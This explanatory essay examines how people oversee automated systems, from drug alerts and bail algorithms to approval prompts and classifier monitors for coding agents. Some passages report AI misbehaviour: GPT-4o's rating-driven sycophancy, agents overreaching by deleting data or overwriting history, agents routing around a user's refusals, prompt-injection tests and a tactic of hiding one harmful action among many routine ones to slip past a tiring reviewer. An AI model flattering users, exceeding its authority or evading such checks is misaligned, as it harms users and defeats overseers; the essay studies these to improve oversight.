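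Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, found that switching off such alerts for a whole hospital was risky, because doctors' knowledge of the drugs varied and departments differed in how routinely they monitored patients. An alert that a kidney specialist doesn't need may be the only warning a junior surgeon gets. For industrial alarms, Herrmann suggests that before raising a threshold, operators look up past cases in which the alarm was right and check whether it would still have sounded at the higher setting.

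Feedback from operators can also distort the data that developers use to judge a system. The 2026 test of Epic's model counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert could prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version arrived. That is reassuring, but all four health systems had already been using the old version's alerts, so the earlier rates may have been distorted too.

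### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Researchers call this tendency *sycophancy*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how user ratings contributed to it.

During this stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

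A simple example with invented scores shows how this can happen:

| | Main score | User rating | Total at 80% main, 20% rating | Total at 60% main, 40% rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | **0.74** | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | **0.72** |

Neither answer has changed, but giving ratings more weight makes the flattering one win. Training then makes flattery more common across millions of conversations.

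OpenAI went ahead with the release although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Its standard evaluations looked good, and people seemed to like the model in a trial with a small share of users. OpenAI later called the decision to launch "the wrong call". None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the trial was a poor safeguard against it because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped to cause the problem.

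The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials looked good.

OpenAI calls its account an early assessment, and the company changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may help with advice that people come to regret, but some people stay satisfied with flattery for a long time. The promise to let testers' doubts block a release is more useful because it doesn't depend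 on what users enjoy.

### California's disengagement reports

For about a decade, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report every year how often the automation *disengaged*, or handed control to the test driver. Journalists and companies used the figures to rank the technology by miles per disengagement.

The rankings were unreliable because companies used their own judgement about what to count under the rule, which covered failures of the technology and cases where safety required the driver to take over immediately. Apple reported roughly one disengagement per mile for 2018. Counting only "important" disengagements, those that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation, it reported about one per 2,000 miles since July of that year.

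Companies also drove on different roads. For 2019, Baidu reported one disengagement per 18,050 miles, better than Waymo's one per 13,219. But Baidu's figure was based on six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, and a year earlier the company had reported one every 206 miles. Waymo and Cruise argued publicly that the measure was a poor guide to safety. A company could improve its figure by testing on easy streets or, more worryingly, by having test drivers wait longer before they intervened.

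The reports still gave the public a regular figure from every company testing in the state, and a company that kept its routes and definitions constant could use them to track its own progress. They were much weaker evidence for comparing companies.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that end disengagement reporting. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and included routine and precautionary interventions. Companies must now report cases in which a test driver takes over because of a system failure, defined as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automation from reliably doing its part of the driving. They must also report hard braking, miles travelled and *immobilisations*, in which a driverless car gets stuck and needs human help, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous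 Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

Under the new measures, a cautious test driver who takes over early no longer makes the company look worse. Counting immobilisations also captures a problem that disengagement reports could not, since a car with nobody in it has no test driver to take over. But the definition of a system failure may leave out some of the most important cases. If the sensors and software are working normally and the car misjudges what a pedestrian will do, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. Hard-braking reports will catch some of these cases, but not those where the driver steers away in time.

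A better way to use a takeover is to work out what would have happened without it. In 2020, Waymo published an analysis of 6.1 million miles driven with test drivers aboard, in which it simulated what its cars would have done if the drivers had not intervened. It counted 47 collisions or other contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated. A company has an interest in the results of its own simulations, so a regulator would need to check a sample.

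## Approving an AI agent's actions

An *approval prompt* asks the operator to allow or refuse one action before an AI agent takes it. Because harmful actions are rare, most prompts interrupt people over something harmless. Each prompt also holds up the work until somebody answers, so developers have good reason to look for alternatives.

One alternative is a *standing rule*, a decision the operator makes in advance to allow, refuse or ask about a whole class of actions. Another is to have a second AI model review the agent's actions in the operator's place. Each design can let the inbox agent delete the invoices by mistake:

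| Design | What happens before the deletion | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | The agent waits for the operator's answer | The operator clicks "allow" without reading |
| Standing rule | The software checks whether a rule covers the deletion | The operator allowed deletion of old mail with newsletters in mind, and the rule also covers invoices |
| Review by a second model | The model compares the deletion with what the operator asked for | The model takes "tidy my inbox" as permission to delete invoices |

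### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code combines all three designs in its auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes what happens when the agent proposes an action:

1. If the action only reads or searches files, or if one of the user's narrow standing rules allows it, it goes ahead.
2. If it edits a file inside the project folder, it also goes ahead, because developers can normally review and reverse such edits with version control, software that keeps earlier copies of their code.
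3. Most other actions, such as shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), go to a *classifier*, a model that decides whether to allow or block them. It starts with a quick yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick check flags the action, the classifier examines it again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
5. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach. After repeated blocks, the decision passes to the user, or the software ends the run if no user is present.

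Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages it has read. The agent's explanations therefore cannot influence the classifier, and instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page do not reach it. But the classifier's input doesn't always show where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier cannot check whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

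Anthropic tested the quick check alone and then both checks together:

| Test | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones by employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreach missed, out of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 artificial ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

*Overreach* is an action beyond what the operator asked for or authorised. The second check cuts unnecessary blocks about twentyfold but more than doubles the miss rate, the share of overreach that gets through. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

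In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

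### How Codex differs

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, relies more on a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits which files and network connections the agent can use. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes this technical limit from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask for approval. Under one policy, Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set, while under another it works freely inside the sandbox and asks only when it needs to go outside it.

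By default, an agent's requests for approval go to the user, but in a mode called Auto-review they go to a second agent. OpenAI separates the two roles because an agent trained to finish its task may treat an approval as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should go ahead. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer checks whether the action would send private data to untrusted destinations, search for passwords, do lasting damage to security, or cause destruction that may be irreversible.

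| | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading, edits to project files, and actions covered by narrow rules | Most actions that stay inside the sandbox |
| Goes to the second model | Most other actions, including shell commands | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| Status | Default for individual and team subscribers | Optional |

A shell command that damages only the project would therefore go to Claude Code's classifier but could run unreviewed in Codex. But a sandbox still limits the damage when the reviewer makes a mistake. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company uses both protections for its own staff. The setup requires the sandbox, turns on Auto-review and requires approval before the agent contacts an unfamiliar internet domain.

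OpenAI reports that sessions with Auto-review stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. Auto-review approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

### The case for making auto mode the default

In August 2026, Anthropic gave four main reasons for making auto mode the default in Claude Code:

1. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, which suggests that many approve prompts by reflex.
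2. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.
3. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat.
4. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

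Anthropic concluded that auto mode is at least as safe as a typical user clicking through prompts. In October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for the same subscribers. Companies that adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes with it. Each part of Anthropic's argument deserves close examination because the company benefits if customers get more done, and it ran or commissioned all the tests behind the decision.

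### What a 97% approval rate means

A high approval rate does not show that users are careless. If 97 of every 100 prompts concern harmless actions, a perfect reviewer approves 97%. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves an even larger share, and boredom cannot explain its rate. The same problem arose in interpreting doctors' overrides of drug alerts, because many of the doctors had good reasons.

The comparison with plans is also inconclusive, because a developer may reject a plan simply to get a neater approach, whereas taste rarely affects whether to approve a request to run a test. The 39% does show that users are willing to say no when they have a reason.

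Users' settings are better evidence that they find prompts a burden. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either run Claude Code with its permission prompts off or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. Broad standing rules often have nearly the same effect as turning prompts off. As of June, 5% of command-line users had a rule letting it run any shell command, and another 43% had one letting it run any program in a language such as Python.

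Auto mode adds a check for people who had stopped seeing prompts. But the new default mainly affects people who had never changed the setting and were still getting prompts. For them, it improves oversight only if the classifier checks actions better than they did.

### The planted commands

Anthropic's experiment addresses that question most directly. A research vendor recruited testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran.

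Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode alone caught 89.0% of them. Stopping a command if either the tester or auto mode objected would have caught 943, or 89.6%, so having a person review every prompt as well would have added about 0.6 percentage points.

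The testers also did worst on the commands that auto mode missed, where a second check would have been most useful. They refused only 5% of these, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. Commands that are hard for the classifier to recognise seem to be hard for people too.

Developers working on their own code would probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, because the testers worked in a test environment, where they had nothing to lose if a database was deleted. But developers would have to catch more than six times as many as the testers did to match auto mode, and having a stake in the code seems unlikely to make that much difference.

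Auto mode's 89% may overstate how much it catches in ordinary use, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Real overreach often looks like a reasonable way to finish the job, and the classifier caught 83% of the 52 real cases in March. Anthropic has since revised the classifier, so the two figures may describe slightly different systems.

The decline from 17% to 5% fits *approval fatigue*, the loss of attention to prompts as their number grows. Fatigue may not explain all of it, because people who click through quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic does not say whether it randomly assigned when the dangerous command appeared. Even early in a session, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Most of their failures must therefore have another cause, such as not understanding the command or not expecting anything to go wrong, which fewer prompts would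 not fix.

### The flagged sessions

Data from real sessions avoid the problem of testers having nothing at stake. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database.

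But Anthropic did not assign users to a mode at random. It advises users to review high-stakes changes by hand, so manual sessions may have involved live systems more often, where mistakes do more damage. The "manual approval" category also includes people whose broad standing rules let many commands run without a prompt.

The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mode has 10,000 sessions, 24 of them seriously harmful. If the system flags 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes are equally safe. The bias could also make auto mode look less safe than it is, because its longer sessions give more opportunity for harm. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the rate of harm across all sessions in each mode.

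### Outside tests

Other organisations tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

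Trajectory Labs tested *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded, so this test shows little about what the classifier adds. Auto-review made a larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the attack success rate from 19% to about 6%.

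In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and that it was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. It repeated this advice in August. The advice is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's experiment, in which testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, unless people read much more carefully when the stakes are high. They may well do so, but the experiment did not test it. Until someone does, the safest choice for high-stakes work is to keep the classifier on and also have a person review the change.

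### People who did better, and rules that did worse

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without programming experience were much better at refusing unwanted actions. The experiment's 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions it proposed, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

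One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only the actions that a model referred to them. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Design | Average number of prompts | Overreach blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt for every action | 18.0 | 60% | 142 seconds |
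| Prompts for actions a model referred | 10.0 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

Standing rules gave the least protection because most of them still left the decision to a prompt. Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask" and then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among participants who saw every action. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under standing rules, participants had approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

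Yan could not establish why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that their rules already protected them. Part of the difference arises because people who chose "never" saw no prompts that they could refuse, but that cannot explain why more overreach went ahead overall. Yan also recruited some participants only for the standing-rules group, after random assignment had ended. Excluding them made the gap slightly larger but left only 16 people in that group.

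Some of this overreach may have been welcome. Yan defined overreach as going beyond the assigned tasks, which included calling the airport to confirm a flight. Of the 34 people who saw every prompt, 30 allowed that call. Excluding it, this group blocked about 68% of overreach.

The middle design also differs from auto mode in that Yan's model could not block an action, only allow it or refer it to the participant. It referred all seven overreach actions, so a person approved every one that went ahead. If the model had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, along with 3 of the 11 necessary actions.

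Programmers and non-programmers seem to misuse standing rules in opposite ways. Many Claude Code users allow so much that their rules offer little protection, while most of Yan's participants postponed the decision. Narrower rules might help both groups. Yan suggests that if a user keeps approving messages to one person, the software could offer a rule for that recipient and still require approval for new ones. The user should have to confirm the rule, since repeated approvals may only mean that they have stopped reading the requests.

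### Why 60% and 13.6%

Yan's participants who saw every prompt refused about 60% of overreach, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Expertise cannot explain this difference, because the people without a software background did better. Nor can personal stakes, since neither group had anything to lose. The studies differed in several other ways:

- Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount. Anthropic's testers had to recognise the danger in a command.
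- Supervising the assistant was the whole task in Yan's study. For Anthropic's testers, the prompts interrupted other work.
- Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, so participants soon learned to expect it. Anthropic planted one dangerous command per session.
- Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, while some of Anthropic's testers had already seen more than 50.

Reviewers probably miss a much larger share of problems when problems are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A working agent rarely proposes anything dangerous, so Anthropic's setup is more realistic in this respect. Yan's result suggests what better wording and undivided attention might achieve, but an experiment would have to vary them separately to measure the effect of each.

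### What developers report

Developers' own accounts fall between the results of the two experiments. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. About 48% of those who answered the questions on permissions said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

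Most respondents also said they paid more attention to riskier requests, and 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. This would support Anthropic's advice about high-stakes work if people do what they say. But people tend to overstate their own diligence, and neither the interviews nor the survey involved watching anyone answer a prompt.

A refusal can also be ambiguous. When one interviewee refused several requests while debugging, the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Claude Code encourages such changes of approach by telling a blocked agent to look for a safer route. This helps if the user objected to a particular command, but not if they objected to the goal. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend letting people choose between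 refusing an action and ruling out the whole approach.

Developers who carefully review the code their AI agents write do not necessarily review the agents' actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Approving actions this way is a problem even when the code is reviewed, because an action such as reading a password file may leave no trace in the code.

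Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and see more prompts. The survey can't show what causes the difference, but it gives little support to the idea that warning developers about incidents will make them read prompts.

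### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures that Anthropic published in February 2026, from before auto mode became the default. New Claude Code users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The share of the agent's turns that users interrupted also rose with experience, from about 5% to 9%.

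Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each step to watching and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the increase may come from users adjusting the product to their preferences as they got to know it. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

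More interruptions do not necessarily make up for fewer approvals. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These interruptions help get the work done, but many have little to do with preventing harm. An interruption also comes too late to stop an action that takes effect at once, such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

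### When more prompts make oversight worse

If each prompt uses up some of the reviewer's attention, asking about everything can be less safe than asking about some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation of 125 actions by a coding agent, 83 of which need a person's approval or should never run. A program scores the risk of each action and either allows it or sends it to a reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to some number of reviews *C*, then loses two percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%:

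*Chance of catching a dangerous action at review n = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), but never more than 1 or less than 0.2*

If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches everything at the 20th review, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards. Sending more actions to the reviewer means that the program wrongly allows fewer, but the reviewer also tires sooner. The simulation gave these results:

| Reviews before attention declines (*C*) | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
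|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one harmful action among many routine ones. In the simulation, a policy that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the harmful action through 40% of the time after 50 routine ones. A policy that sent 26% to the reviewer stopped the harmful action every time after 50 routine ones, but it also failed once the attacker added enough routine actions.

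Turan makes clear that these results follow from the assumed decline, not from observing people. Results from Anthropic's testers offer some support for the decline, but the testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early on, while the simulation assumes reviewers start at 100%. If reviewers are that poor when fresh, there is less to gain from preserving their attention with fewer prompts, and more to gain from a program that can block actions itself. Turan's program can't do that, so the simulation is a better guide to prompts than to auto mode.

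### Reviewing the result instead

Some approval prompts don't give the operator enough information to judge the action. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents that destroyed, damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could allow this. Problems with user approval contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do; some reports fell into both groups. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

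Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent work first and having the user review its changes afterwards. Their system, YoloFS, keeps the agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. It interrupts the user only when the agent seeks access that the user's rules do not yet cover, such as a first attempt to read a private key, because a secret cannot be taken back once disclosed. In 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and users had to respond less often.

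This approach would also help with edits to project files, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. Developers can recover an overwritten file from version control only if they saved the earlier version there, and some of the reports involve work that nobody had saved. However, YoloFS can't undo a sent email or a payment. It also postpones the user's decision until the end of the session, when they review a list of changes, and the tests did not measure how carefully people read that list before accepting it.

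## Overriding a recommendation

Many automated systems only give advice. A court's algorithm may recommend jailing a defendant until trial, but nothing happens until a judge decides. A judge who releases the defendant anyway *overrules* the recommendation. A pilot who overrides an autopilot, by contrast, is intervening in a system that is already flying the aircraft and will carry on if the pilot does nothing.

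Overriding a recommendation takes no physical effort, but it is hard to tell afterwards whether it was a good idea, because the recommended action never happened.

### Measuring the quality of overrides

An override rate does not show whether people overrule a system wisely. Suppose two doctors each receive 500 recommendations and overrule 50 of them:

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
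| Patients who come to harm after the 50 overrides | 4 | 4 |
| Patients who would have come to harm under the advice | 10 | 1 |
| Effect of overruling | 6 fewer | 3 more |

The last row measures quality by comparing what happened in the overridden cases with what the recommendation would have produced in the same cases. A hospital can calculate the second row from its records, but the last row requires estimating the outcomes of treatments that patients didn't receive.

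In some settings, only one kind of override produces evidence of whether it was right. If a judge releases a defendant whom the algorithm would have jailed, court records show whether the defendant came back for trial, but if the judge jails someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns how that person would have behaved. Cancer screening has a similar gap, because when radiologists dismiss something an AI tool flagged, the flag counts as a false alarm unless a cancer appears later. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes researchers who think longer follow-up could show that some of these flags were correct.

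*Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a paper with a company-affiliated author, argues that a doctor's override is a rich signal of expert preference, similar to the ratings developers use to train language models. This is true if the doctor's judgment is sound, but a model trained on a doctor's mistaken overrides would learn those mistakes. The records would not reveal them, because they show only the outcomes of the treatments the doctor chose.

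### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates the missing outcomes in cases decided by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm there scored each defendant's risk of *misconduct*, defined as missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before trial. The judges overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

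Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants. The algorithm would also release 80, but only 70 of them are the same people. The records show how the judge's other ten behaved, while the algorithm's other ten sat in jail. Angelova and colleagues filled this gap in three steps:

1. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge did not look worse merely for being more lenient.
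2. They used the fact that the court assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift, so all judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their records show how that whole group behaves when free. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%.
3. They repeated this for a range of risk scores, which gave the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at every judge's release rate.

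The results, from 37,855 cases, were poor for the judges:

| Who goes free | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|
| The defendants whom the judges released (83%) | 15.9% |
| The defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing (just over 80%) | 13.8% (estimated) |
| Everyone | 14.7% (estimated) |

Releasing everyone would have led to a lower misconduct rate than the judges' own decisions did. The people they jailed must therefore have been safer, on average, than the people they released. The figures imply that only about 9% of those jailed would have committed misconduct if released, although this estimate is very imprecise.

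Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that the other 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random, though the true figure could plausibly be as low as about 40%.

The better and worse judges overruled the algorithm at similar rates and for apparently similar defendants, so a court could not have told them apart by tracking override rates. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while free before trial.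 Years of experience made no clear difference, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

The findings depend on how Angelova and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes. When they made only best-case and worst-case assumptions about the jailed defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. They also assumed that judges' only legitimate aim was to prevent misconduct. The law in that city supports this assumption, and the results barely changed when they counted only violent crime.

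### Child-welfare screeners

Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better at spotting faulty recommendations. They decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, using a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. For the highest-risk cases, the tool displays "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, a technical fault made it miscalculate some of its inputs, often by recording a zero where the files contained something else. Workers therefore sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and checked whether the workers had followed the faulty ones. Among cases displayed with a score of 11 to 15, they found:

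| Displayed score | Sent for investigation | Investigated families whom the county then offered services |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than it should have been | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

Workers who followed the tool blindly would have investigated both groups equally often. The actual workers also resisted some scores that were too high, investigating 66% of all cases marked mandatory but 57% of those the fault had wrongly marked that way. This second effect is smaller, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such clear pattern for lower scores.

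The researchers attribute the result mainly to the workers' access to the call and to the county's full records, which were still correct when the score was wrong. The workers had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. Workers hired since may never have learned to do so, and the study cannot show whether they would catch the same errors.

### What would reconcile the two results

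Angelova and colleagues compared judges with a working algorithm, whereas De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether screeners noticed that a tool was broken, so both results could hold in the same office. A worker might catch a score that a fault has made badly wrong, and still make matters worse by overruling an accurate score in an ordinary case.

The workers also had different information. The screeners had the call and hundreds of data items, while the judges usually decided from a short report before a hearing of less than five minutes. If this explains the difference, people should overrule a system well when they have relevant facts that it lacks and enough time to use them. The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm fit this explanation, since they seem to have made better use of such facts.

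*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a trial in Colorado, also supports this. It randomly gave or withheld an algorithm's advice in child-protection cases, with a sample of 4,681. Child injuries fell by 29% when workers had the advice. These workers looked more closely at other information and chose children at greater risk whatever their score, rather than simply following the scores. Workers and algorithm together also did better than the algorithm would have done alone, according to the paper's estimates. Hospital records were a useful measure of injuries because they cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families.

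A direct test would give the same workers correct scores in some cases and faulty scores in others, and vary how much of the file the workers could see. Running it on live reports of child abuse would be unethical, but researchers could use old cases with known outcomes.

### Doctors and radiologists

Breast screening comes close to such a test, because researchers can have old scans reread and check who later developed cancer. In Britain, two people read each scan, and arbitration settles disagreements. HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* describes an analysis of 175,000 women that tried AI as the second reader. In one part, 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 disputed cases. They overruled many of the AI's false alarms, which made the screening more accurate. But they also overruled it in some cases where the woman was later diagnosed with cancer, and those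 overrides would have looked correct without the long follow-up.

Trials of radiologists and AI working together provide stronger evidence about patient outcomes but less about overrides. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 105,934 women in which 1.55 per 1,000 developed a cancer between screenings when radiologists had AI support, compared with 1.76 under the usual double reading. AI-supported screening was therefore at least about as safe, but the trial does not show whether the radiologists improved on the AI when they disagreed with it.

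A smaller trial tested whether doctors reject bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. Half received advice with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice had no errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

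The trial shows that training and a free choice did not protect these doctors from bad advice. It had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better by ignoring the AI. There were errors in half the cases, probably far more than a useful tool would make.

The right to overrule a system is much less useful to people who see its answer before forming their own, though experience helps somewhat. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

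### Letting people adjust a forecast

People may also reject good advice because they cannot change it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, paid participants to predict accurately how pupils had ranked on a maths test. Participants had to choose between their own forecasts and those of a statistical model that they knew made errors. Some could use the model's forecasts only as they stood, while others could adjust them a little.

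In the first experiment, about a third of participants chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with about three quarters when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentile points. In a second experiment, roughly 70% still chose the model when the permitted change was reduced to 5 points and then to 2. Participants seemed to want some control over the forecasts but to care little about how much.

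Participants who could adjust the model's forecasts predicted more accurately, mainly because more of them used the model. Tight limits on the adjustments kept them from making the forecasts much less accurate.

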